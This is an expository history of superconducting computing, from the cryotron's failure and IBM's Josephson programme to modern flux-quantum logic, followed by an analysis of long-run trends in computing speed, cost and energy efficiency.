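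Lightning produced 320 patent applications, more than 160 published articles and 71 university theses. It also supplied a fast diode for the memories of HARVEST, a large computer that IBM delivered to the agency in 1962. RCA's study of a small, very fast "scratchpad" memory anticipated the cache, the fast memory where modern processors keep recently used data. Hogan counts high-speed measuring instruments among the main achievements and judges the whole project a success because it encouraged industry to build faster circuits. But none of the three favoured approaches produced the thousand-megacycle machine Canine had asked for. Hogan concedes that the cryotron did not scale to high speed as people had hoped, and Snyder writes that most commercial computers after Lightning relied mainly on advances in transistors and integrated circuits.

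Personal computer processors reached 1,000 megacycles, or one gigahertz, in March 2000, more than 43 years after Canine's demand. AMD and Intel announced silicon chips at that speed within days of each other.

### What went wrong at IBM

IBM had taken up the cryotron before Lightning began. After Buck presented it at a meeting in the summer of 1955, James Crowe of IBM devised a memory cell that stored a bit by trapping a magnetic field in a hole in a superconducting film. Crowe showed that the cell could operate in 10 nanoseconds, about 100 times as fast as the ferrite-core memories then coming into use. The physicist Richard Garwin predicted that 300 million such bits would fit in a cubic foot. Armer's brain in a cubic foot would have needed about 33 times that many elements. By the end of 1956 Garwin was running a cryotron programme with around 100 staff, but he left within months to work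 on particle physics.

The programme made the 135-cryotron memory plane that appeared on a magazine cover in 1961, but IBM could not make such circuits consistently. In its final report for Lightning, the company described its yields as erratic and insulation as the most important obstacle. The insulator, silicon monoxide, formed mechanically stressed films, and the heated source sometimes spat out particles during evaporation. A new group under Holly Caswell spent about 18 months revising the process and in autumn 1962 reported good yields for circuits of about 30 cryotrons.

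Around the same time, three IBM researchers measured individual cryotrons whose control strip ran along the gate instead of across it. Some were up to 100 times slower than expected. The *L*/*R* calculation assumes that the gate reaches its full resistance at once, but in these gates the film first turned resistive at a few scattered points, and the resistive regions then spread slowly through the rest of it. The change also absorbed heat, as melting ice does, which slowed it further. According to Gallagher and colleagues, IBM's researchers responded by giving up on fast logic and aiming for cheap memory.

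### The argument of 1962

At the conference where Campaigne spoke that December, two cryotron specialists, W. B. Ittner of IBM and Martin Cohen of Arthur D. Little, discussed whether the device had a commercial future. Arthur D. Little was a Massachusetts company that built helium liquefiers and had its own cryotron programme.

Ittner did not think the remaining technical problems required a fundamental breakthrough. But he saw nothing useful that only cryotrons could do, so they would have to be cheaper than other components. Drawing the masks for a complicated logic circuit took about an hour of labour per cryotron, so designing a 5,000-cryotron circuit would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a factory would have to sell thousands of copies to recover the money. Each circuit needed several dozen precision masks, which wore out because workers had to keep cleaning evaporated metal off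 them. Refrigerators were so expensive that they virtually ruled out cryotrons for any application, though Ittner expected their price to fall.

He thought memory was the most suitable use because its repeating pattern reduces design work and its planes need few outside connections. Superconducting sheets also shielded the output from noise, so the signal stayed just as clear in larger arrays, which was not true of magnetic films. He considered general logic the least promising use because he expected cryotrons with parallel strips to be only about as fast as good transistor circuits. Measurements by his IBM colleagues suggest they were slower than that.

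Cohen reported that simple cryotron circuits ran at between one and 20 megacycles. The best ones, which used an extra steady current to bring each gate close to switching, had delays of about five nanoseconds. A resistive gate had a resistance of only one to 100 thousandths of an ohm, so even a little unwanted inductance in the wiring slowed the circuit. For example, a gate of ten thousandths of an ohm with 100 picohenries (trillionths of a henry, the unit of inductance) has a time constant, *L*/*R*, of 10 nanoseconds. Heat could be a stricter limit, because the gates worked within half a degree of their critical temperature and warming by a few hundredths of a degree changed how they behaved.

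He was more hopeful about the cost of large systems. If a suitable refrigerator cost $30,000 and each memory plane $100, a superconducting memory would become competitive with cores at about a million bits, where the refrigerator would add three cents per bit. That limited the market to large computers. The UNIVAC 1107's main memory ranged from about 590,000 bits to about 2.4 million, depending on the configuration.

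More broadly, Cohen argued that manufacturers sell millions of simple resistors because everyone can use them, but a more complex part is cheaper than the separate pieces it replaces only if enough customers buy it to cover the cost of the specialised machinery. The electronics industry could move gradually to larger parts as it grew, whereas cryotron makers had to start with a large system because a small one would not justify the cost of its refrigerator. Nobody had yet built a circuit with more than a few hundred cryotrons, and Cohen concluded that the world might not be ready for them.

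### Memories that search by content

Ittner and Cohen both thought the cryotron might find a market in associative memory. An ordinary memory returns the word stored at a given address, whereas an associative memory compares a query with all its stored words at once and finds the ones that match. Every cell must therefore store a bit and do some logic, which suited the cryotron because it could do both. Ittner doubted whether many customers would want such a memory.

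Albert Slade's group at Arthur D. Little delivered a working associative memory to the National Security Agency around 1965, according to the Computer History Museum. The programme then wound down. IBM had designed a cryogenic associative processor for the US Air Force but could not make cryotrons reliably enough to demonstrate a design with 2,300 of them.

IEEE Spectrum (May 1966) described a far larger processor that Texas Instruments was developing under J. Paul Pritchard, with a capacity of 250,000 bits. It would consist of 50 arrays, each measuring 1.7 by 3.4 inches and containing about 30,000 connected gates, for a total of about 1.5 million gates, or six per bit. Pritchard had also conceived a way to pattern cryotrons with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that silicon manufacturers also used.

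The arrays had to be made with very few faults. If faults occur independently and one bad gate spoils an array, then for half the arrays to work, only about one gate in 43,000 can be faulty. Four years earlier, IBM had been pleased with good yields on circuits a thousandth of the size. Designers could relax the requirement by including spare cells or leaving out faulty ones, which is easier in an associative memory because it finds data without using their location. But they would still have to test the cells in liquid helium to find the faulty ones.

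### Why the transistor won

Buck died suddenly in May 1959, at the age of 32, but other groups kept developing the cryotron. IBM worked on it for almost six years after his death, and Slade's memory and the Texas Instruments processor came later still. By 1961 General Electric had demonstrated an integrated cryotron memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time, according to Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*. These dates don't support the claim by Hertz (2021), in *From an Unearthed Time Capsule, MIT Discovers Replacement for Josephson Junctions*, that the technology "more or less died with" Buck. He might have solved some of the problems that stopped these groups, but the field still had people and money after his death.

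Slow switching explains the failure of cryotron logic better than the failure of cryotron memory. Transistors had reached 200 megacycles by 1962, while Cohen's simple cryotron circuits reached 20 at most. But a slower memory device could still have succeeded if it had been cheap.

Cryotron circuits were hard to repair, which made large memories riskier. Campaigne had warned that a cryotron assembly "had better be right" before it went into the helium. Nobody could reach through the flask's two-inch neck to fix it, and it warmed up and stopped working once it was lifted out, so faults were hard to find. Cooling and warming could also create new faults, because the layers contracted by different amounts and cracked the insulation. Arthur D. Little reduced the cracking by building circuits on metal instead of glass, but the simplest superconducting memory, a continuous sheet, could not use a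 metal backing. Engineers might have accepted these problems if the circuits had been reliable when they left the factory.

The more serious problem was the combination of cooling and manufacturing. An expensive refrigerator makes sense only if many cryotrons share it, and Campaigne pointed out in 1962 that once a machine has a helium bath for a few, adding many more costs little extra. But manufacturers could reliably make only small cryotron circuits. Silicon manufacturers also had poor yields, and their first circuits were very expensive for what they did. But they could sell a single-bit chip to a customer who needed only one, then use what they learned to make a slightly larger chip. Cryotron makers had no comparable small product to sell while they improved their process.

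A General Electric researcher told Mody's source that he expected the end of cryotrons once he understood that silicon circuits could work in large arrays and, "unlike cryotrons, worked at room temperature". General Electric and most of its competitors gave up around 1962. IBM's memory project lasted until early 1965, ending partly because its projections for cryotrons no longer looked attractive beside those for magnetic cores and films. The project had also missed its targets for yield and reliability. In the final report, Caswell wrote that the need to make whole circuits from films had at first seemed an advantage but became the cryotron's downfall.

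## Can superconducting logic still overtake silicon?

When IBM ended its cryotron project early in 1965, the IBM researcher Juri Matisoo was already working on a faster superconducting switch. A cryotron was slow because its gate had to change from a superconductor into an ordinary metal. Matisoo's switch, demonstrated in 1966, avoided that change by using a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a barrier so thin that electrons can tunnel through it.

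### How a Josephson junction switches

In 1962 the British physicist Brian Josephson predicted that a current could cross such a barrier without any voltage to drive it. Two researchers at Bell Labs confirmed this the next year. The electrons in a superconductor move in step, like a single wave, and the junction's behaviour depends on how far the wave on one side is ahead of the wave on the other. If φ is this difference, measured as an angle, then

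*I* = *I*<sub>c</sub> sin φ

*V* = (Φ<sub>0</sub> / 2π) × (rate of change of φ)

where *I* is the current, *V* the voltage and *I*<sub>c</sub> the critical current, the most that can cross without a voltage. Φ<sub>0</sub> is the flux quantum, *h*/2*e*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* the charge of an electron. Magnetic flux through a superconducting loop comes in multiples of this amount.

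While φ stays constant, current flows with no voltage. If a circuit pushes more than the critical current through the junction, φ grows and a voltage appears. Gallagher and colleagues compare the junction to a particle on a corrugated surface that tilts more steeply as the current increases. At the critical current, the particle leaves its groove and rolls downhill at a speed that corresponds to the voltage. With little friction, it keeps rolling even after the tilt decreases, but with enough friction it stops in the next groove. IBM built its logic on the low-friction behaviour, and most later designs use the high-friction kind.

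### IBM's Josephson computer

IBM's Josephson programme grew to well over 100 people during the 1970s, and the US government provided some of the money. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, put the total cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. IBM wanted a machine organised like its silicon mainframes but much faster and more compact, and planned to start with a small prototype called the Josephson Signal Processor.

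In an IBM gate, the supply current flowed through the junctions with no voltage. The gate switched when current in a control line created a magnetic field that lowered the junctions' critical current below the supply current. Its voltage jumped to about three thousandths of a volt and drove the supply current into an output line, which controlled the next gates. A cryotron produced only millionths of a volt, so it moved its current much more slowly. An IBM gate stayed at its new voltage until the supply current dropped almost to zero, so IBM used an alternating supply that reset all the gates at the end of each cycle.

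In test chains, a gate took as little as 13 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), comparable to silicon circuits of the early 2000s. In the early 1980s IBM's team tested part of the planned prototype in liquid helium. Signals passed through about ten levels of logic on three chips, and the system completed a cycle in 3.7 nanoseconds (about 270 megahertz), close to the target of 300 megahertz. Ten delays of 13 picoseconds add up to only 0.13 nanoseconds, so switching took up little of the cycle, as with magnetic films. The cache memory was behind schedule, so the test used a one-nanosecond delay line in its place. IBM never produced a reliable design for the memory.

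IBM cancelled its Josephson programme on 23 September 1983. Gallagher and colleagues put silicon's progress, which was funded by chip sales, first among the reasons. IBM expected that a Josephson machine, even with a working memory, would be only about three times as fast as a silicon one at its introduction, and that the lead would shrink. The logic also had limits. If the supply reversed too quickly, a gate could jump straight to the opposite voltage without resetting, which made cycles shorter than about a nanosecond impractical. Thermal noise could switch a gate by accident, so critical currents had to stay above about 100 microamperes. Smaller gates would therefore carry the same current in less space and heat the chip more.

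Manufacturing was less of a problem than it had been for the cryotron. By mid-1983 a development line was making test chips with 1,000 to 2,000 devices, whose critical currents varied by 10 to 15 percent in either direction.

Japanese laboratories began intensive work on Josephson circuits around 1980, according to Physics Today, and continued after IBM stopped. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-bit microprocessor running at 1.1 gigahertz and a memory of about 4,000 bits. Tech Monitor reported that Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory had built a four-chip computer and claimed it could execute a billion instructions a second. By then IBM had a silicon memory chip of about 5,000 bits that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature.

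### Logic with single flux quanta

In 1985 Konstantin Likharev and colleagues at Moscow State University proposed rapid single-flux-quantum logic, which avoids the reset problem. Each junction has a small resistor across it, which acts as friction. When the junction switches, φ advances by one full turn and stops. By the voltage equation, the resulting pulse must have an area of exactly Φ<sub>0</sub>, or about one thousandth of a volt for two picoseconds.

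These pulses carry the data. A gate receives regular clock pulses, and a data pulse that arrives between two of them represents a one, while the absence of a pulse represents a zero. The gate stores a one as a single flux quantum in a superconducting loop until the next clock pulse releases it. A steady current keeps each junction at about 70 percent of its critical current, so a small pulse can switch it.

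Small circuits of this kind are very fast. *Ultra-Low-Power Superconductor Logic* (2011) lists a frequency divider that worked at up to 770 gigahertz and a simple microprocessor that worked at 20 gigahertz. *Implementation of Energy Efficient Single Flux Quantum (eSFQ) Digital Circuits* (2012) describes cooled receivers that run at tens of gigahertz and are used for satellite communications and signals intelligence.

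Large circuits were much harder to build, partly because of the steady currents. Tolpygo (2016) calculated in *Superconductor Digital Electronics* that a million junctions with a typical critical current of 175 microamperes would need 122 amperes. The most anyone had successfully supplied to such a chip was about 3 amperes. From about 2004 to 2014, the largest working circuits of this type stayed at around 12,000 junctions.

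Quentin Herr of Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, and his colleagues introduced reciprocal quantum logic as an alternative in 2011. It uses alternating current, which passes through transformers and can power many junctions in series, so the total current hardly increases with the size of the circuit. A binary 1 is encoded as a positive pulse followed by a negative pulse.

Three years later the US intelligence agencies' research funder, IARPA, started the Cryogenic Computing Complexity programme, which aimed to build a prototype of a complete superconducting computer running at 10 gigahertz. Meeting its goals would have required the number of junctions per circuit to double every year, whereas over the previous 25 years it had doubled every four and a half years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Tolpygo works, adapted a manufacturing process with eight layers of niobium wiring for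 the programme. The programme also produced a module of nine Northrop Grumman chips on a superconducting carrier, which *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic* (Johnson, 2025) shows among the laboratory's achievements. The module is useful evidence about packaging, but it is much less than the complete computer IARPA wanted.

IARPA wanted a way to save energy. Tolpygo estimated that the most powerful supercomputer of 2015, scaled up to a billion billion operations a second, would use about 800 megawatts. The American target was about 20. Silicon nearly met that target in 2022, when the Frontier supercomputer reached this speed using about 21 megawatts.

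### The cost of cooling

A refrigerator needs power to move heat from a cold chip to a warm room. The laws of thermodynamics set the minimum. To remove one watt at 4.2 kelvin and release it at 300 kelvin takes at least

(300 − 4.2) / 4.2 ≈ 70 watts

Real refrigerators need several times more. If a refrigerator uses *r* watts for each watt it removes, an operation that uses energy *E* on the cold chip costs (1 + *r*)*E* in total. To break even, the cold chip must therefore use no more than 1/(1 + *r*) of the energy that a room-temperature chip uses for the same operation. Tolpygo's figures for real machines give these results:

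| Refrigerator | Watts needed to remove one watt at 4.2 K | Most energy the cold chip can use, as a share of the warm chip's |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 70 | 1/71 |
| Large helium liquefier, drawing about 400 kilowatts | 352 | 1/353 |
| Small cooler, removing about 1.5 watts | 3,520 | 1/3,521 |

Room-temperature computers also need cooling. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 used 17.8 megawatts to run and another 6.4 megawatts for cooling. Counting the cooling power would relax the requirement for the large liquefier from 1/353 to about 1/260. On the other hand, the table leaves out the heat that enters the cold space through cables.

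Supporters think flux-quantum logic easily meets the requirement. *Deep Neuromorphic Networks with Superconducting Single Flux Quanta* (2023) puts the energy of one switching event at about 0.2 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). It concludes that an operation would use several orders of magnitude less energy than in silicon, even including the energy for cooling.

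Tolpygo's figure for one switching is almost the same, about 0.25 attojoules. When the particle drops into the next groove, it loses energy equal to the steady current times Φ<sub>0</sub>, which the resistor turns into heat. But an operation on a single bit takes about ten switchings. Tolpygo also imagined a superconducting processor with 1.4 billion junctions, to match the number of transistors in a 2014 Intel chip, running at the same 4 gigahertz. The junctions would produce 0.71 watts of heat, but removing it would take 250 to 2,500 watts, compared with the 88 watts the Intel chip used.

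That estimate assumes that a junction does about as much computation as a transistor. Working circuits suggest this assumption is not too harsh on superconducting logic. A superconducting unit for adding 32-bit numbers had 16,830 junctions, while a 32-bit adder in silicon needs about 3,000 transistors. Including the energy for cooling, the superconducting unit did between 0.13 and 1.3 billion additions per joule, and the Intel chip did 2.27 billion operations per joule. Tolpygo conceded that removing the resistors that supplied the steady current might improve the superconducting result tenfold, which would make it competitive if it shared a large refrigerator.

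More generally, cooling alone saves no energy. To avoid errors from thermal noise, a switch typically has to use around 10,000 times the thermal energy *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. Cooling the switch from 300 to 4.2 kelvin therefore lets it use 71 times less energy. But even with an ideal refrigerator, each joule used on the cold chip requires 71 joules in total, including refrigeration, so the saving disappears. With a real refrigerator, the cold switch requires more energy in total than one at 300 kelvin.

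This argument applies to switches that lose their energy each time they operate. It does not apply to wires, which account for much of the energy used in silicon chips but have no resistance in superconducting ones. It also does not apply to circuits that can change state without losing most of the energy that protects them from noise.

### The flux parametron

The adiabatic quantum flux parametron is a circuit of this kind. Its inventor, Eiichi Goto, had earlier invented the parametron, a phase-locked oscillator used in Japanese computers of the 1950s. The superconducting version stores a bit as a flux quantum in one of two energy valleys, left for zero and right for one. Each cycle starts with only one valley. An alternating current slowly raises a ridge in the middle, and a weak input signal tips the circuit to one side as the ridge forms. Once the ridge is high, noise is unlikely to flip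 the bit. The circuit loses very little energy because it stays near the bottom of a valley throughout.

According to Tolpygo, these circuits are truly efficient only up to about 7 gigahertz, which limits their speed. *High-Temperature Superconductor Quantum Flux Parametron for Energy-Efficient Logic* (2023) recounts that researchers paid them little attention at first because rapid single-flux-quantum logic was much faster. Interest returned when energy became more important.

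Johnson's comparison is the best case for superconducting logic. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers uses about 40,000 attojoules in 5-nanometre silicon and 0.4 with flux parametrons. When the energy for cooling is included, the advantage is still about a hundredfold. Moving a bit takes about 100,000 attojoules in silicon and 0.1 along a superconducting line, an advantage of about a thousandfold with cooling included. These figures describe small circuits and single connections, but a complete computer also has to distribute clock signals, store data and communicate with the outside. In 2021 Japanese researchers announced a prototype flux-parametron processor, MANA, with more than 20,000 junctions. They estimated that it used 80 times less energy than a comparable silicon design, including cooling.

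### Density, memory and data

In 2016 the largest flux-quantum circuits had about 100,000 junctions, while silicon chips routinely had more than 10 billion transistors. Tolpygo recalled an earlier forecast of circuits with a million junctions by 2005 and superconducting supercomputers by 2011. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has since made a chip with about a million junctions, but it is a shift register, which repeats one simple cell and passes bits along a line. Nvidia's Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors, so silicon's lead has grown from about 100,000 times as many components to about 200,000 times as many.

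Better factory equipment alone has not closed the gap with silicon. By 2016 superconducting factories could make features as fine as those of Intel's 1997 Pentium II, which had 7.5 million transistors, yet nobody had made a superconducting processor of similar complexity. Each junction normally needs a resistor beside it and a coil or length of wire to provide inductance. Together these parts limited practical circuits to between 2 and 4 million junctions per square centimetre. Tolpygo calculated that even circuits with much smaller junctions, no resistors and two layers of junctions would reach a maximum of about 500 million per square centimetre.

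Memory is difficult for a related reason. A loop that holds one flux quantum must have an inductance of about Φ<sub>0</sub> divided by its critical current. At 100 microamperes, that is 21 picohenries, which takes about 35 micrometres of the narrow niobium wire in the Lincoln Laboratory process. A lower current would require an even longer wire and let noise disturb the bit. By 2016 the laboratory had made a shift register whose cells each held one bit and measured 20 by 15 micrometres. A fast memory cell in 5-nanometre silicon takes up about 0.02 square micrometres, or 1/15,000 of that area.

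Films of niobium nitride offer a partial solution. The electrons that carry the current in these films resist changes in speed, which gives the wire an inductance of about 4 picohenries per micrometre, so the same loop would need only about 5 micrometres of wire. The laboratory is using such films in a process that it expects to reach 100 million junctions per square centimetre.

A machine could instead keep most of its data somewhere warmer, but it would then have to move the data in and out. If receiving a bit released 100,000 attojoules at the cold end, the amount Johnson gives for moving a bit in silicon, receiving a terabyte a second would release 0.8 watts. Even a large liquefier would need about 280 watts to remove that heat. A cold processor therefore has to do a lot of computation on each bit it receives.

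### What laboratories had built by 2026

Imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, has the most ambitious published plan. The plan replaces niobium with niobium titanium nitride, which stays superconducting up to about 13 kelvin and survives processing at 420°C, so ordinary chip factories could handle it. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm2* (2023) identifies the main obstacles to reaching its density target as making fine features, distributing power, and magnetic flux, which can get trapped in the films as a chip cools and disturb the circuits.

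TechRadar described a superconducting computer the size of a shoebox that would do 20 billion billion operations a second on 500 kilowatts, 20 times the capability of Frontier. However, the shoebox figure is for 16-bit numbers, and Frontier's is for 64-bit numbers, which take far more work. A fairer comparison is between this projected machine and Nvidia's GB200, which has been on sale since 2024. Johnson lists the GB200 at 20 million billion operations a second on 2,700 watts. Per joule, the shoebox computer would do about five times as many operations. For numbers of the same size, the advantage would be larger, because Nvidia's figure is for numbers with fewer than 16 bits.

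*From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2025) reports that by October 2025 imec had made wires 50 nanometres wide, junctions, capacitors and three levels of wiring. Imec's roadmap runs to 2030 and includes up to seven levels of wiring, with memory chips at 77 kelvin linked to processors at 4 kelvin. Keeping memory at 77 kelvin makes sense because an ideal refrigerator needs only about three watts to remove one watt of heat at that temperature.

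Adhimi (2026), in *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm*, reported that in September 2026 imec announced a circuit with three levels of wiring and a density of 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre. Imec had also narrowed its wires to 30 nanometres. This is progress in manufacturing, but the density is about a hundredth of the 400 million that imec is aiming for, and only about three times the 1.3 million that Lincoln Laboratory had reached in a working shift register by 2016. The circuit does not support imec's 2024 description of its technology as scalable to high densities and already 500 times beyond the state of the art.

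Snowcap Compute, a California start-up whose chief technology officer is Quentin Herr, wants to sell superconducting chips for artificial intelligence. It raised $23 million in June 2025 and recruited a former chief executive of Intel to its board, according to Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). The company calls its design the first commercially viable superconducting computing platform. The investment shows that some people with chip industry experience take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the chips work. It is also a small fraction of what IBM reportedly spent.

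Yokohama National University demonstrated a multiplier in 2025 that, according to Johnson, uses about 0.6 attojoules per multiplication at one gigahertz, far below the break-even point. But its 1,624 junctions take up 4 square millimetres. A GB200 performs about 10 million billion multiplications a second, and as many additions. If each Yokohama multiplier finished one multiplication per clock cycle, it would take ten million of them, covering 40 square metres, to match the GB200's multiplication rate. At 100 million junctions per square centimetre, they would fit in about 160 square centimetres, but the flux parametrons they are built from may not reach that density because their transformers are hard to shrink.

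To overtake silicon in general-purpose computers, superconducting logic therefore needs to become much denser and to have a good cold memory, and nobody has yet demonstrated either. Johnson proposes starting with a narrower task, processing radio signals from large arrays of antennas. This task mostly involves multiplying and adding a steady stream of numbers, and it often needs little memory.

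## How much faster have computers become, and what produced the gains?

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides data for checking Campaigne's estimate that vacuum tubes gave 2,000 times the capacity of relays and made each calculation 200 times cheaper. Yale economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 methods and devices, from hand arithmetic to 2006 personal computers. He measured speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

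The typical calculator of 1900 to 1939 was about 18 times as fast as that person, and the typical computer of the 1950s was 118,000 times as fast. That is a gain of about 6,600. The typical machine of the 1940s, when relays and tubes were both in use, was 1,670 times as fast as a person, so the gain from there was only about 70. Campaigne's 2,000 lies between the two. The cost of a million units of computing fell from $92 before 1940 to 76 cents in the 1950s, in 2006 prices, or by a factor of 120. (Nordhaus's table prints $76.40 for the 1950s, but his growth rates only fit 76 cents.)

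Campaigne's estimate therefore looks reasonable for its time, but the later gains were far larger. Between the 1950s and the early 2000s, the amount of computing a dollar could buy increased by a factor of more than five billion.

### Four measures of progress

"Faster" can mean a higher clock rate, a faster top machine, more computing per dollar or more computing per joule of energy. These measures have grown at very different rates:

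| Date | Typical clock rate | Fastest machine, operations per second | Computing per dollar (1950s = 1) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 25 kHz | 5,000 additions (ENIAC, 1946) | 0.03 | 0.03 (ENIAC) |
| 1960s | 1 MHz | about 3 million (CDC 6600, 1964) | 23 | – |
| 1970s | 5.6 MHz | 160 million (Cray-1, 1976) | 1,300 | 1,400 (Cray-1) |
| 1990s | 182 MHz | 59.7 billion (June 1993) | 37 million | – |
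| 2000–2006 | 1.8 GHz | 281 trillion (Blue Gene/L, November 2006) | 5.6 billion | 200 million (Blue Gene/L) |
| Latest | 1.55 GHz (LineShine, 2026) | 2.2 billion billion (LineShine, November 2026) | 8 to 70 times the 2006 level (2022) | 52 billion (LineShine) |

The clock rates and prices up to 2006 are Nordhaus's medians for each period. The speeds from 1993 onwards come from TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since then. Its latest list (TOP500, 2026) ranks LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, first at 2.198 exaflop/s. An exaflop/s is a billion billion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, where each operation is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part.

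The clock rate rose about 70,000-fold in roughly 60 years and then stopped rising. LineShine runs at about one and a half times the thousand megacycles that General Canine demanded in 1956. The other three measures kept rising, but more slowly than before. The speed of the fastest listed machine doubled every 1.1 years from June 1993 to November 2006, then every 1.3 years on average until November 2020, when the Japanese machine Fugaku led the list with 442 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s). Since then, doubling has taken 2.6 years. TOP500 (2020) already described a "flattening performance growth curve".

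### How far can the records be trusted?

No single test covers the whole period, because a test that suits a modern computer would have been impossible on ENIAC. Nordhaus joined several measures end to end. For the oldest devices he used the time needed for an addition. For machines from the 1940s to the 1970s he relied largely on formulas that combined arithmetic speed with memory size and word length. One of them, by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, is

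speed = (6 + log<sub>2</sub> *M* + *w*/2) / ((7*a* + *m*)/8)

where *M* is the size of the memory, *w* the word length, *a* the time for an addition and *m* the time for a multiplication. The top line estimates how much information each operation handles, and the bottom line is the average time of an operation if a program does seven additions for every multiplication. For recent machines Nordhaus used SPEC, a set of real programs that includes a chess player, a compression tool and a simulation of air pollution.

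An error where two parts of the series are joined would carry through to every later figure. To check for such errors, Nordhaus timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer, which took 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications and 315 seconds to do a trillion additions. Using Moravec's formula, these times imply that the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the joined series. The 15 percent difference is very small relative to the total increase, although the check covers only arithmetic.

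Modern tests disagree more. Nordhaus compared two sets of office programs on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months. Performance per dollar grew 24 percent a year on one set and 38 percent on the other, and he could not find out why. From 1992 to 2002, one magazine's test results grew 52 percent a year, compared with 62 percent in his own series. These are logarithmic rates, so the gap over ten years is a factor of 2.7. That is a large difference when measuring growth over one decade, but it hardly matters when the total rise is a factor of several billion.

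His prices also depend on assumptions. He spread the cost of a machine over its life, assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. He also counted the whole price of a computer as the price of computing. In 2005 a Dell that sold for $809 contained a processor priced at $218, and much of the rest paid for other components, such as the disk and case, and for software. Processing power alone therefore became cheaper somewhat faster than his series suggests.

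Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the record to 2022. They joined three editions of SPEC by using machines that had taken more than one of them, and matched the scores to chip prices from websites for computer enthusiasts. For graphics processors they used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in artificial intelligence. These data give operations per second on 32-bit numbers for each dollar of price. Coyle and Hampton state growth in base-10 logarithms and Nordhaus in natural ones, so their percentages look comparable but are not. Converting both to doubling times gives:

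| Period | What buyers got for a dollar | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Whole machines | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | Whole machines | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | Whole machines | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | Whole machines | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | Whole machines | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Whole machines | 1.1 |
| 2000–2005 | Ordinary processors | 1.5 |
| 2005–2015 | Ordinary processors | 3.4 |
| 2015–2022 | Ordinary processors | about 21 |
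| 2006–2015 | Graphics processors | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics processors | 3.7 |

The figure of 21 years is an average of four SPEC scores that moved in different directions. Two measure throughput, or how many tasks a processor completes in a given time, and on these computing per dollar doubled every six or seven years. The other two measure how fast a processor finishes a single task, and on one of these computing per dollar fell. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for chips with good floating-point performance pushed up prices, and that pandemic shortages may have raised them further.

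Nobody knows exactly how much of the world's computing moved to graphics processors, so any combined figure for computing per dollar depends on a guess. Coyle and Hampton estimated that computing per dollar improved by about 4 percent a year after 2015 if graphics processors' share reached 5 percent by 2022, and by about 21 percent a year if it reached 50 percent.

Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the decade after 1975. His typical machine of the 1980s had half the memory of his typical machine of the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers were replacing large ones in the sample. If so, this shift caused part of the slowdown and perhaps part of the fast recovery after it.

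TOP500 has always used the same test, Linpack, in which each machine solves a huge set of simultaneous equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Results from different years can therefore be compared without combining different tests. But Linpack suits supercomputers unusually well, because they can do many operations on each number they fetch from memory. A second test, HPCG, uses equations in which most terms are zero, so machines spend much more of their time waiting for data. LineShine also ranks first in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) list, but at 22 petaflop/s, 1 percent of its Linpack speed.

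### Computing per joule

The best-known record of computers' energy efficiency comes from *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011), which found that efficiency had doubled roughly every year and a half for more than six decades. Koomey and colleagues divided the number of computations a machine did in an hour at full load by the electricity it used. They took most of the speeds from Nordhaus, so any error in how he joined his data also affects their results.

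The energy efficiency of computers was already doubling every 18 months before transistors were used. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, used vacuum tubes and drew 150 kilowatts. Koomey explained in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) that making parts smaller and closer together improves both speed and efficiency, whatever the parts are.

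According to DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, this growth slowed around 2000 to a doubling about every 2.6 years. Doubling every year and a half gives a hundredfold gain in a decade, while doubling every two and a half years gives a sixteenfold gain. Both rates are for computers running at full load. Most computers spend much of their time idle, and Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reported that efficiency in idle and standby modes had been improving faster than at full load.

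Comparing ENIAC with LineShine gives a rough check on the efficiency trend over the whole period. ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second, using 30 joules for each, while LineShine does 52 billion operations per joule, an improvement of about 1.6 trillion times. But half of Linpack's operations are multiplications, and a multiplication took ENIAC 14 times as long as an addition. If ENIAC had alternated the two, it would have done about 670 operations a second, and the improvement would be 12 trillion times, about seven times the addition-only figure. Doubling every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years since then would give 15 trillion. The close agreement is partly luck, because the comparison ignores the fact that LineShine's numbers are longer than ENIAC's.

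### Moore's law

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* for the magazine Electronics in 1965. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of packaging over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to contain a fault. In any given year, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Moore observed that this number, then about 50, had been doubling roughly every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, bringing the number to 65,000 by 1975.

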